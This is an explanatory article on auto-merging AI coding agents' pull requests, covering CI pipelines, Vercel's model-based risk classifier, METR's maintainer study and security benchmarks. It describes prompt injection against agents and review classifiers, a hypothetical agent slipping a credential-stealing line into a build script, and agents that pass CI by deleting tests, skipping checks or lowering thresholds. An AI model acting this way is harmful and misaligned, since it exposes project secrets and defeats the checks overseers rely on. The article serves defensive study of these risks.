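# Automatic merging of AI-written code changes and the risk of malicious changes that pass the tests

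## How a proposed change becomes merged code

Automatic merging adds a proposed change to a software project without any further human decision, as soon as the change meets conditions that the project set beforehand. Usually the main condition is that the project's automated tests pass. The practice has become a security question because AI coding agents (programs built on language models that write, run and submit code largely on their own) now produce so many changes, while the number of lines a person can read in a day has not grown to match. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* reports that an agent takes part in more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and that one developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch.

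Passing tests are evidence about the behaviour they exercise and little else. A malicious but passing change is one that passes every automated test but does something harmful that its project did not ask for.

### From the agent's branch to a release

In a hypothetical example, members of a tennis club book courts through a small web service. Its list of bookings leaves out the last entry on every page, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The code is in a repository, which stores every file and its history. The live service runs the code on the repository's main branch. The agent works on a separate branch, a parallel line of changes, inside a temporary environment. GitHub says its Copilot agent can run tests and style checks in such an environment before pushing anything to the repository.

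The agent corrects the faulty line and adds a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. It also adds an unrequested line to the build script, the file of commands that turns source code into a runnable program. That line sends credentials from the build machine to an outside server.

Next the agent opens a pull request, which is a request to merge its changes into the project's main code. Anyone with access can read the diff, the line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes. In this case the diff is perhaps fifteen lines long, and all but one of them are good.

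A pull request normally starts continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of each proposed or merged change. Each CI job runs on a machine called a runner, which usually exists only for the length of the job. A workflow file in the repository sets the job's commands and permissions. Some jobs also have access to secrets, which are credentials such as access tokens or cloud keys, because building or publishing software often requires logging in to other services. For this reason, a push from GitHub's own agent does not start CI by default. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a person has to press a button first, and should inspect the change before doing so, especially any edit to a workflow file.

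Each job reports a result, and the project can make merging depend on some of these results, which GitHub calls required status checks. "All checks passed" is a slightly weaker statement than it sounds. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a check that ends as "skipped" or "neutral" also satisfies the requirement, and any person or program with write permission can set a check's status unless the project names the app from which it accepts the result.

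Merging then makes the change part of the main branch. Busy projects often put a merge queue before this step. GitHub's *Merging a pull request with a merge queue* describes how the queue reruns the required checks on the change combined with the latest main branch and the changes ahead of it in line.

After the merge, CI typically runs again to build the version that users will get. The club then puts the new version on its servers, or a library's maintainers publish a new package. Some projects require a person to approve the release first. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends a list of people who must manually approve each deployment to production. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, lets maintainers hold a new version back until one of them approves it with a second login factor, according to Releasebot's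 *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), which reprints GitHub's announcements. Such an approval usually comes after the build has finished, so it protects the people who install the release but not the secrets on the runner.

### Three rules for merging

Projects differ most in what they require for the merge itself. Many require a person's approval. On GitHub, the project sets how many approving reviews a pull request needs. It can also cancel an approval when new commits (saved changes) arrive, so that nobody can add unreviewed code to an approved change. When Copilot wrote the pull request, the approval of the developer who asked for the work does not count, and somebody else has to approve it. Otherwise, one person could direct the agent and then approve its output.

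How much protection the rule gives depends on diff review, in which a person or a model reads the changed lines before merging. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of an industry framework for protecting the path from source code to finished software, lists two ways review fails: a reviewer approves a change without reading it, or reads a harmful change that looks benign. Its working draft states that SLSA does not currently address either threat. A repository's administrators can also skip review, because GitHub exempts them from its branch protection rules by default.

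A second group of projects merges changes without human review. Auto-merge means merging a pull request without further human action once set conditions are met. A test-only gate is an auto-merge rule whose only condition is that the automated tests pass. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* explains that auto-merge waits for all required reviews and required checks, so a project that requires checks but no reviews has a test-only gate as soon as someone with write permission turns auto-merge on. The tennis club's tests cover the booking list but not what the build script sends over the network, so the change merges. SLSA treats a robot account that can submit changes without review as a separate threat, and its remedy is for two people to review every change, including those that robots write.

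The newest arrangement requires passing tests and approval from an automated reviewer, a language model that reads the diff. In August 2026, GitHub extended its Copilot reviewer to pull requests opened by bots, including its own coding agent (GitHub, 2026). A few days later, it announced that the reviewer's approval can count toward the number of approvals a repository requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). This second feature is in preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen file paths. A team could, for example, let the model approve documentation but require a person to approve build scripts. Together, the two features appear to let an agent's change reach the main branch without a person reading it.

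Adding a model that reads the diff is certainly somewhat safer than relying on tests alone, since the model at least has the extra line in front of it. Releasebot reproduces GitHub's estimate that the three tiers of its reviewer find 57%, 61% and 67% of the real issues in a pull request. GitHub identified those issues by comparison with what other agents and humans flagged. Most are ordinary bugs, so the figures reveal little about how well the reviewer detects deliberate harm. GitHub raises the rate by running several reviewers at once. If each has probability *p* of finding a given bug, and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.6, that is 84% with two reviewers and 94% with three. But copies of one model share blind spots, so their misses are not independent. GitHub reports diminishing returns after the third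 run, which is why it mixes models from different companies. Someone who sets out to hide a line will look for the blind spots that the reviewers share. GitHub's guide to agents' pull requests advises teams to run the automated review first and not to let it replace the human one.

Estimates of how often people merge agents' code without reading it are rough. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a count by Duma and colleagues in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of a human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among repositories with agents' pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Its sample includes only public GitHub repositories, and companies may behave differently with their private code. A missing review also doesn't prove that a change was merged on passing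 tests alone, since a developer can read a diff and merge it without recording a review.

### When a changed line runs

After the agent pushes its branch, a changed line can run in CI before the merge, in the build after the merge, and in production, where the service handles real users. The stages at which it runs depend on the file. The table includes install scripts, which a package manager (the tool that fetches outside libraries) runs automatically while installing a package.

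| Where the line sits | CI before the merge | Build after the merge | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow file | Usually | Usually | No |
| Build script | If CI builds the program | Yes | No |
| Install script of a dependency | If CI installs the package | If the build installs it | Rarely |
| Test | Yes | If the tests run again | No |
| Application code | If a test reaches it | Rarely | When a user's action reaches it |

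People tend to forget that a test is itself code, with free access to the machine that runs it. MITRE's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attack methods, covers harmful commands in the workflow file and in the files it calls, including scripts, unit tests and linters (the tools that check style). *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that, among projects that merged some pull requests unreviewed, the rate of unreviewed merging was 69% for agents' changes to tests and 25% for their bug fixes. The paper interprets the gap as triage by perceived risk. That triage is reasonable if the risk is bugs, but a test file can do as much harm on a runner as a build script can.

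Build-time exfiltration is the sending of secrets, source code or other data out of a runner while a build or test job runs. It relies on egress, meaning network traffic that leaves a machine. Suppose that the tennis club's CI job holds a cloud key and has an open connection to the internet. CI builds the service before testing it, so the extra line runs and sends the key to somebody else's server before the first test starts. The tests pass. An hour later, a careful reviewer notices the line in the diff and rejects the pull request, which keeps the line out of the main branch but comes too late to protect the key.

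No merge rule could have prevented the theft of the key, because a merge rule governs only what enters the main branch. The reviewer's refusal was still useful because it kept the line out of the post-merge build, which may hold more powerful credentials. It would also have kept harmful application code from reaching users. But protecting the key required a control that acts earlier. MITRE advises projects to avoid running unreviewed code in CI or, if they must run it, to use isolated machines without access to secrets. Blocking outbound network traffic from the runner would also have worked here, because the line could not have sent the key anywhere.

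GitHub's approval button for CI is a control of this early kind. There is an equivalent for strangers' pull requests, and GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to inspect the proposed changes before they let anything run. Approval slows an agent down because it cannot see test results until somebody presses the button. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that removes the wait for teams that accept the risk. On the settings page, GitHub warns that unreviewed code from the agent may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. If a project turns this setting on and also uses a test-only gate, the agent's code can reach the main branch without any person approving it.

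### Careless changes, malicious changes and their sources

Much harmful code is not malicious. GitHub describes code written by agents that compiles and passes every test but is still wrong, for example because it lacks a permission check on a path that no test covers. A careless change attempts what the project asked for and does it badly, while a malicious change also does something that the request doesn't explain. If the booking fix had shown one member's reservations to another, it would have been careless, but quite possibly more harmful to the club than a stolen key.

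Careless and deliberate flaws need different remedies. For a critical flaw on an untested path, SLSA proposes requiring tests to cover at least 95% of the code. This helps against carelessness because someone can write down in advance what the code should do, such as what a booking list should show. It helps much less against an author who can read the tests and avoid what they check.

At least five different parties could have added the extra line to the build script, and in most of these cases the diff would look the same. If the repository is public, an outside contributor can submit the line from a fork, a personal copy of the project. Many projects require approval to run CI only for first-time contributors. OWASP points out that an attacker can get a harmless typo fix accepted, and the next pull request then runs without approval. It is easier still for someone with stolen credentials,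 who can push the line from an account that the project trusts. MITRE records that Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading malware, used stolen accounts to create a malicious workflow file.

A malicious change may also come through the agent itself. Agents read bug reports, comments and web pages, where a stranger can plant text that the model follows as an instruction. This attack is known as prompt injection. An agent may also pursue its assigned task by harmful means without any outsider involved. Reviewers already know a mild version of this. According to GitHub, some agents that fail CI get it to pass by removing tests or skipping checks. It is debatable whether "malicious" is the right word for a program with no ill will, but the project still ends up with a harmful change it did not ask for. Rules that sort changes by the sender's standing do little against someone using a stolen account or a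 misled agent, because both use accounts with good standing. This is a fair argument for GitHub's default of treating its own agent as an outside contributor.

The remaining source is a compromised dependency, an outside package that the service relies on and that someone has put harmful code into. MITRE's examples include packages that APT38, a North Korean hacking group, poisoned so that the harmful code ran on developers' machines or in CI during installation. The tennis club's build script doesn't have to change for this to happen. The agent updates a package, and the diff shows a new version number and a new entry in the lockfile, which fixes the exact version or content hash (a fingerprint of the contents) of every dependency. The harmful lines are in the package, which the pull request's reviewer does not see.

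## Merging without a human reviewer at Vercel

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, published in April 2026 by the web-hosting company Vercel, is an unusually detailed account of merging without human review. The monorepo, a single repository that holds several products, contains the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow, dashboards and internal tools. It receives over 400 pull requests a week. A person used to have to approve every pull request. Now an agent reviews and merges 58% of them, and the average time to merge has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9.

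Vercel made the change because its reviews were slow and seemed to achieve little. Reviewers approved over half of the pull requests without writing a comment, and they approved 18% in under five minutes. The company calls the old rule "theater", which is slightly overstated, because many good changes need no comment and five minutes is enough to read a small change. Mandatory review also means that an attacker who steals one developer's account still needs someone else to approve the change, even if that person approves it carelessly. When an agent gives the approval, one stolen account may be enough, as long as the change looks harmless.

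### How the system sorts changes

First, a classifier running on Google's Gemini model reads each pull request's diff, title and description and labels the change high or low risk. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure count as high risk, and a person must review them. The low-risk list covers visual changes, documentation, tests, refactors (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and features that are switched off. The agent approves low-risk changes, and its approval satisfies the branch protection rule that used to require a human.

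The classifier must begin its answer with word-for-word quotes from the diff and end with the risk level, so that the label is based on the changed code and not on a reassuring title. If it finds no evidence of risk in the code, it labels the change low risk. Vercel tuned the system to err towards high, because a mistaken "high" leads to one unnecessary review, while a mistaken "low" ships risky code that nobody has read. Vercel reports that the classifier marks 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk, compared with 0.2% of styling changes. About one security change in twelve therefore gets the wrong label, even though presumably nobody was trying to hide anything in those changes.

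Two rules don't use the model. A pull request that touches 100 or more files always counts as high risk. A person must also review any change to the paths listed in the repository's CODEOWNERS file, which names the people responsible for particular files. The CODEOWNERS rule is probably the most valuable part of the design against deliberately malicious changes, because it depends only on which files a change touches, and clever wording can't alter that.

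Vercel expects people to attack the classifier. The model has no tools and can return only one of two labels, so a pull request that manipulates it can gain an approval but can't make it run code or open files. The system strips invisible characters, which can carry hidden instructions, before the model reads anything. First-time contributors never get automatic approval. If the model fails or returns an invalid answer, the pull request goes to a person. Vercel tests the classifier against three simulated prompt injections at every deployment, and the classifier must withstand all of them. The company doesn't claim that these measures stop every attack, and it cites work by Carlini and colleagues that broke twelve published defences against prompt injection at success rates of 71% to 100%.

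If the tennis club used this system, the extra line in its build script would probably count as infrastructure and go to a person. The same line in a test file would fall into a category that Vercel rates as low risk. The classifier might still flag the line, since it is part of the classifier's input. But the categories describe which part of the product a change touches, and the danger here is that the change does something nobody asked for. If CI runs the test before the merge, the line also runs regardless of how the change is labeled.

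### The rollout and its results

Vercel introduced the system in three phases. In the first, the classifier labelled every pull request but had no other effect, while the team spent about three weeks rewriting the prompt until the labels were accurate enough. In the second, the agent posted its label and reasons as a comment, with a link for reporting mistakes. Its approval counted only in the third phase. Before starting, the company decided to end the experiment if the revert rate exceeded 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if there were more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, or if a team came to oppose the system. A revert undoes a merged change in the code, and a rollback returns the live service to an earlier version.

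The agent let 671 low-risk pull requests through without review, and engineers reverted none of them. They reverted two of the 513 low-risk pull requests that people did review, or 0.39%. At that rate, one would expect 2.6 reverts among 671 changes, and none at all about 7% of the time, so the data can't show whether the two groups' revert rates differ. Rollbacks fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week, and Vercel traced none of them to an automatically approved change. One of the rolled-back changes, which altered how the site redirects visitors, had caused an incident. The classifier had labelled it high risk, and a human reviewer approved it anyway.

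Vercel calls the 513 reviewed changes a control group, but it did not assign them at random. Review of low-risk changes had become optional, and these seem to be the 43% that someone chose to review anyway. People tend to ask for review of the changes they are least sure about, so the reviewed group was probably riskier from the start. The 58% in the title is also hard to reconcile with the experiment. The 671 unreviewed changes are 57% of the low-risk changes, so their share of all pull requests must have been smaller. Either more engineers have stopped asking for reviews since then, or Vercel calculated the two figures differently.

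For security, the effect on the remaining reviews is the more interesting result. A reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5. Large high-risk changes waited 9.0 hours for a first review, down from 24.7. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. The warning that the agent posts on every high-risk change may have prompted some of that increase, but a prompted concern is still useful. Careless approvals of high-risk changes stayed at about 12%.

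As a side effect, the busiest time for merging moved from mid-afternoon to between six and ten in the evening, and weekend merges increased. This is convenient for the engineers, but more changes now go live when few colleagues are around to notice something odd.

### What a low revert rate leaves open

Vercel is reporting on its own system and sells AI tools to developers, including the gateway that carries the classifier's requests. But it published some unflattering details, such as the incident and the careless approvals that persisted, which makes the rest of its account easier to believe.

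The bigger problem is that engineers revert a change only after they notice that it broke something. A line that copies a credential to an outside server breaks nothing and leaves the page looking the same. The revert count would still be zero if one of the 671 changes had been malicious and had worked as intended.

Even for ordinary faults, zero reverts out of 671 is compatible with a true revert rate of up to 0.6%, at 95% confidence. About 230 of the 400 weekly pull requests (58%) merge unreviewed, so a 0.6% rate would mean more than one bad change a week. A company can tolerate that if the bad changes are layout bugs, but not if they steal production keys, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

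Vercel says that a successful attack would at worst get one low-risk pull request approved automatically, and says it watches revert and rollback rates for signs of trouble. This seems too relaxed, because an attack succeeds when a dangerous change is labelled low-risk, and those rates rise only after somebody has noticed the damage. A better test would plant harmful changes among ordinary ones and count how many the classifier labels low-risk. The existing injection tests check whether hidden text can sway the label, not whether the classifier recognises harmful code.

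### Merging on passing checks alone

Vercel's agent at least reads the diff. GitHub's auto-merge, which predates today's coding agents, does not. GitHub's *Pull request auto-merge is now generally available* (2021) promoted the feature as a way to avoid waiting for slow CI jobs before pressing the merge button. This carries little risk if a colleague has already approved the change. But if passing tests are the only requirement, the extra line in the tennis club example merges whether it is in the build script or in a test.

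The feature's one safeguard against late additions is that GitHub turns auto-merge off for a pull request if someone without write permission pushes new changes to it. A push from an account with write permission leaves auto-merge on, so the safeguard doesn't protect against a stolen account or a misled agent with write access.

Makers of coding agents have since built on auto-merge. Anthropic's *Preview, review, and merge with Claude Code*, from February 2026, introduced two switches in the desktop version of its coding agent. With auto-fix on, Claude Code reads the output of failed CI checks and tries to repair the code. With auto-merge on, it merges the pull request once all checks pass, possibly while the developer is working on something else. Anthropic's current documentation, *Desktop application*, adds that the repository must have GitHub's auto-merge enabled first. The repository's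 own rules should therefore still apply, including any requirement for human approval. In a project without that requirement, the agent can write a change, repair whatever fails and merge the result.

GitHub has a similar feature called Agent Merge. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026), developers choose which steps Copilot may take, including the merge itself. GitHub now documents two versions. In the desktop app, Copilot reads the pull request, fixes what is blocking it and merges it as soon as GitHub's rules allow. The cloud version repairs failed CI runs and merge conflicts, and developers can combine it with auto-merge to merge the pull request. They can also set it to start automatically for every pull request they create. The repository's settings also determine here whether anyone else must review the change.

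Checks are weaker when the same program fixes failures and merges the change once the checks pass. GitHub has warned that some agents get CI to pass by removing tests. A person merging the change has a chance to notice a missing test, but when automatic fixing and merging are both on, nobody has to open the pull request.

GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, is moving in the same direction. On 6 October 2026, GitLab (2026) announced "goal-driven flows", in which a developer states an objective and agents carry the change through review, tests, security scans and approvals without a pause between stages. GitLab treats the wait for a person at each step as the problem to solve. It does not specify whether an agent may grant an approval or only collects it from a person, and the security of the flows depends largely on this. If people still approve changes, the flows mostly just ask them faster,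 but if agents approve them, a project would want to know at least as much about those agents as Vercel has published about its classifier. Alongside the flows, GitLab announced a secrets manager that limits each build-time secret to the job that needs it, which reduces what a malicious change can steal regardless of who approved it.

### The volume of agents' changes

The growing number of pull requests creates pressure for these features. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese report on GitHub's annual survey, agents started 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and over 40% in September, when they started 110 million, about six times as many as in March. Kumari reports in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* that merges on GitHub reached nearly four times their level of a year earlier. If a team's workload grew at that rate,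 the 13 pull requests a week that each reviewer at Vercel used to handle would become nearly 52.

Volunteers who maintain public projects face this too. GitHub now lets them cap how many pull requests each user without write access can have open (Help Net Security, *Open-source collaboration is growing worldwide and putting pressure on maintainers*, 2026). The cap limits outside contributors but not a company's own developers, each of whom may be running several agents with full access.

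Projects are also accepting agents' work more readily. In February, they merged 83% of pull requests with agent involvement within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the others. By September, the rate for pull requests with agent involvement had risen to 90%, while the rate for the others had hardly changed, according to @IT. Better code or less thorough review could explain the increase.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. Review records existed for 51.2% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests but only 5.4% of OpenAI Codex's. Projects merged 18,004 of the 21,799 Codex pull requests. Even if they merged every one that had a review record, at least 93% of the merged pull requests had no review record.

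These percentages could be too high or too low. The records may include reviews by bots, in which case people reviewed even fewer pull requests. Developers may also read the changes before opening a pull request, which would leave no review on GitHub. Anthropic's desktop app, for instance, lets them read the diff file by file. Kraishan has no review records for pull requests written by humans, so can't determine whether agents' changes get less review than people's. The sample also covers only public repositories with more than 100 stars and ends in July 2025, well before this year's surge.

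The same study found that projects reverted 6.1% of merged Codex changes within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of human ones. Codex, the agent with the fewest review records, also had the lowest revert rate. This agrees with Vercel's finding that skipping review does not increase reverts. But developers may give Codex easier tasks, and reverts would also be rare if nobody looked closely at the code before or after the merge.

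### Advice to remove auto-merge

Some security tools treat automatic merging as a fault in itself. *Auto-merge configured in pipeline*, a rule in Palo Alto Networks' code scanner, rates it medium severity and recommends removing it, on the grounds that auto-merge logic usually tries to recognise minor changes and an attacker with write access can exploit a flaw in its conditions to get malicious code past review. Vercel's classifier is such a condition, though far more careful than most. An attacker needs a trusted account, a change outside the CODEOWNERS paths and a low-risk label to get past it, whereas write access and passing tests are enough to get past a gate that relies only on tests.

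The advice to remove automatic merging is sound where tests are the only gate and the repository's builds hold valuable secrets. It is less convincing for a system like Vercel's, because removal would send some 230 pull requests a week back to reviewers who used to approve many of them with little scrutiny, and would take their attention away from the high-risk changes. A less disruptive fix would be to take tests off the low-risk list and put test files, build scripts, workflow files and lockfiles under CODEOWNERS. Changes to the files that CI executes directly, or that determine which outside packages it installs, could then merge only with a person's approval.

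## What passing tests show, and METR's study of maintainers' verdicts

A test-only gate lets through every change that passes the tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked maintainers of well-known open-source projects whether they would merge AI-written patches that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half.

### How METR compared tests with maintainers

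The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source repositories. According to the research institute Epoch AI, a model receives the issue and the code from before the fix and writes a patch, which the grader checks with two sets of tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, while "pass-to-pass" tests passed before and should still pass. A test-only gate in a well-tested project runs much the same checks.

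METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). Their projects supply 95 of the 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Of these, 265 had passed the grader. METR used the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the grader rejects good work. The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of the repositories, without being told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

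Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divides every acceptance rate by that figure, so a model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points, and maintainers accepted only a third to a half as many patches as passed the tests.

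Maintainers rejected some patches for code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards, which tests aren't expected to catch. But maintainers also rejected patches that broke other code or did not solve the issue, and the two sets of tests are meant to catch those faults. METR also estimated the task length, measured in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it was about 50 minutes using the grader's verdicts and 8 minutes using the maintainers' verdicts, though METR warns that these estimates are unstable.

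Each model in METR's study had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting would probably solve many of the problems. The maintainers had no CI, and some may have recognised the human patches. On the other hand, METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model tested is about a year old, so the share could well be different today.

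Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has pointed out that tests taken from pull requests sometimes reject valid solutions because the tests were written to validate one specific change. METR checked failed patches and found this problem for only one of 27 issues.

METR's study measured the quality of patches. The models had no instruction to sabotage anything and the maintainers were not looking for sabotage, so we can't use the study to estimate how common malicious changes are or how many of them a maintainer would catch. But it does show that some patches passed the tests without fixing the problem, even though people had screened this benchmark's tests and each issue had tests for its own fix, which many everyday changes lack. If tests miss honest mistakes in the behaviour they were written to check, there is little reason to rely on them for behaviour that nobody wrote a test for.

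### Chosen inputs and all inputs

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Passing a test suite shows that the program gives the right result for every input in the suite. Security requires that the program do nothing forbidden on any input, including inputs that an attacker picks. Passing the tests doesn't show this, because the suite covers only a tiny part of all possible inputs and because a program can return the right result while also doing something forbidden.

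The second gap is enough to let the tennis club's malicious line through. The agent's new test creates 25 bookings, opens the last page of the list and checks that the 25th booking is there. If it passes, that is good evidence that the bug is gone. But the booking list looks the same whether or not the build script has sent out the club's credentials, so more tests of the list would also pass. A malicious change that passes the tests can include a real fix, as a pull request from a Claude Mythos 5 agent did.

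The first gap matters more for application code. Suppose the extra line instead gave administrator rights to anyone who registers under one particular twelve-letter name. There are 26^12, or about 9.5 × 10^16, such names, so trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 3,000 years. Finding the problem by reading the diff is much easier, because the changed lines contain the name, or at least the odd comparison with it.

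Honest agents leave similar gaps by accident. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent frameworks on security tasks. In 170 of 1,030 runs, they confirmed that the code passed its functional checks but was still insecure. One task was to repair code that built a system command from outside input, which lets an attacker run their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but it left the dangerous call in place. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless inputs. All seven frameworks ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents. But tests that use only harmless inputs would miss this flaw whichever model wrote the patch.

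### Would better tests be enough?

Projects should also test for security, and for some properties this works. The tennis club can write a test that logs in as one member, requests another member's reservations and checks that the request is refused. Another test can check that a booking note containing program code appears on the page as plain text. In each case, somebody can name the forbidden event in advance, create the situation where it might occur and see whether it does.

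*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such tests can add. It turns 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 programming tasks in seven languages. The instructions describe what the code should do without mentioning security. Hidden functional tests check whether the code works, and hidden security tests replay a known attack against the running program. Six current agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, passed both kinds of test on only 25.1%. For every agent, about two-thirds or more of the working solutions failed the security tests, and a gate with only functional tests would have merged them.

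*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reported similar results from an earlier benchmark. The agent that solved the most tasks produced working code for 57% of them, and 79.3% of those solutions were insecure. Both benchmarks were limited to tasks where an agent could repeat a known security hole, so insecure code is presumably less common in everyday changes.

The way Wu and colleagues built their tests also shows a limit of the reply. Many of the tests they started with inspected the text of the code rather than its behaviour, and a solution could sometimes pass by including the right comments. Five security experts rewrote the tests with help from an AI agent, and accepted a security test only if it failed on the vulnerable code and passed on the repaired code. This is a sound rule, but it can be applied only by someone who knows the vulnerability and has the repair. A project's testers would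 have to guess which vulnerability the author of a malicious change had chosen.

Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never guarded against weaknesses that depend on an unstated policy. A test cannot check whether guests are allowed to see members' phone numbers if the tennis club has never decided. Even where the rule is clear, passing a test can give false comfort. *DualGauge* (2025), another benchmark of both security and function, found that models often add partial defences that pass some security tests but not the whole suite. Agents' own test runs did not correct this, since they mostly led to fixes for practical problems, such as a server that would not start.

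No test suite can establish that a change does only what its request explains, because that would require a list of every unwanted action. Measuring coverage doesn't help, since a key-stealing line in a test file runs every time and so counts as covered. Some properties are easier to enforce than to test. For example, a project can block a build's network access without predicting every way the build might send data out.

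### What the gate does to the share of malicious changes

An invented example shows how tests affect the mix of changes that reach the main branch. Of 10,000 proposed changes, 10 are malicious. The tests pass 80% of the honest changes and 95% of the malicious ones. The malicious rate is higher because a malicious author keeps trying until the change passes.

| | Honest changes | Malicious changes | Malicious share |
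|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 9,990 | 10 | 0.10% |
| Passed the tests | 7,992 | 9.5 | 0.12% |

The gate has stopped 1,998 honest changes and, on average, 0.5 malicious ones. A change that has passed is therefore slightly more likely to be malicious than one picked at random before testing. Passing multiplies the odds that a change is malicious by the malicious pass rate divided by the honest one, here 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. A gate therefore lowers the share of malicious changes only if they fail more often than honest ones. If only 40% of the malicious changes passed, there would be 4 among the 7,996 passing changes, and their share would fall to 0.05%.

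The 95% is plausible, because an author whose attempts each have an 80% chance of passing has a 96% chance of passing at least once in two independent attempts. Honest authors can retry too, and agents that repair failed checks automatically can keep retrying. As both pass rates approach 100%, the ratio approaches 1, and a pass gives almost no evidence for or against malice.

The tests are still worth running, since they kept out almost 2,000 broken changes. But a project that wants fewer malicious changes needs a check that malicious changes fail more often than honest ones. Suppose a reviewer reads the changes that passed the tests and rejects 60% of the malicious ones and 5% of the honest ones. The malicious share of accepted changes would fall from 0.12% to 0.05%, even though the reviewer misses 40% of the malicious changes.

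### Changes that weaken their own gate

The calculation assumes that the tests stay the same. In most repositories, though, a pull request can edit the tests and the workflow file, and CI usually runs the edited versions. The tennis club's agent could make all the remaining checks pass by deleting a failing test, lowering the coverage threshold (the minimum share of the code that the tests must run) from 80% to 60%, or editing the workflow file so that a security scan no longer runs on pull requests.

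An agent may do this simply to finish its task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studied this using tasks whose written instructions contradict the tests. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so any agent that passes has taken a shortcut. The shortcuts ranged from editing the tests to much subtler tricks in the code. How often agents took them depended on the prompt, their access to the tests and the feedback they received.

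However, people often delete tests because the code they covered has changed, so a deleted test doesn't prove cheating. According to *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), pull requests written with agents more often add tests, while those written by people more often modify or delete existing ones. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of agents' commits add or change test files, compared with 13% of other commits. It also found that 36% of agents' test commits add mocks, which are stand-ins for real components such as a payment service, compared with 26% of other test commits. More tests are welcome, but a test that replaces the network with a mock can't show what the program sends over the real one.

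GitHub advises reviewers to look at changes to CI before application code. They should check whether coverage thresholds have changed, whether any tests have been removed, renamed or marked as skipped, whether the workflow still runs on pull requests, and whether any step has a new condition. Anything that weakens CI should block the merge until the author justifies it. This is good advice, but a test-only gate has no reviewer to follow it.

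The remedy is to list every file that defines the gate in CODEOWNERS, with a branch protection rule that requires approval from someone other than the author. These files are the tests, build scripts and workflow files, as well as the test settings and coverage thresholds. CODEOWNERS must also list itself, and the gate must read the main branch's version of it. Otherwise, a pull request could remove its own approval requirement.

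Approving changes to workflow files adds only modest work. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) found that 2,383 of about 33,580 pull requests by agents, or 7%, changed CI configuration. At Vercel's volume of 400 pull requests a week, that rate would mean at most 28 extra approvals a week, and fewer because Vercel's risk sorting already sends infrastructure changes to a person. Projects merged 67.8% of the pull requests that changed CI configuration and 71.8% of the others, so maintainers seem to have been only slightly more cautious about CI changes.

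Ghaleb considers agents' CI changes as reliable as their other code, partly because CI runs succeeded about equally often for code changes that included them (75.6%) and those that didn't (74.9%). The success rate is nearly useless for judging security, because a workflow that runs fewer checks has fewer ways to fail, so weakening the checks would raise the rate.

Protecting tests takes more review, because agents change them so often. The project would need fewer approvals if agents could add new test files freely and needed approval only to edit or delete existing ones. CODEOWNERS can't enforce this rule because it goes by file path, so the project would need a separate check. Alternatively, CI could run the main branch's old tests against the new code, though tests that the change has rightly made obsolete would fail. Both options protect the tests that decide whether a change merges,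 but not the secrets on the runner.

### How reviewers handle agents' security changes

Separate approval helps only to the extent that the approver reviews the change carefully. Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how reviewers treat agents' pull requests when security is at stake. Both draw on the same 33,596 public pull requests that Kraishan used, so their findings are not independent of each other.

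Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, searched the collection for security terms and had a language model check the results, which left 675 pull requests. Projects had merged 52.4% of them and closed 32.4% without merging, and the rest were still open. The researchers then ran Semgrep, which scans code for risky patterns, on each project before and after the change. In 104 cases (15.4%), the change introduced at least one new warning.

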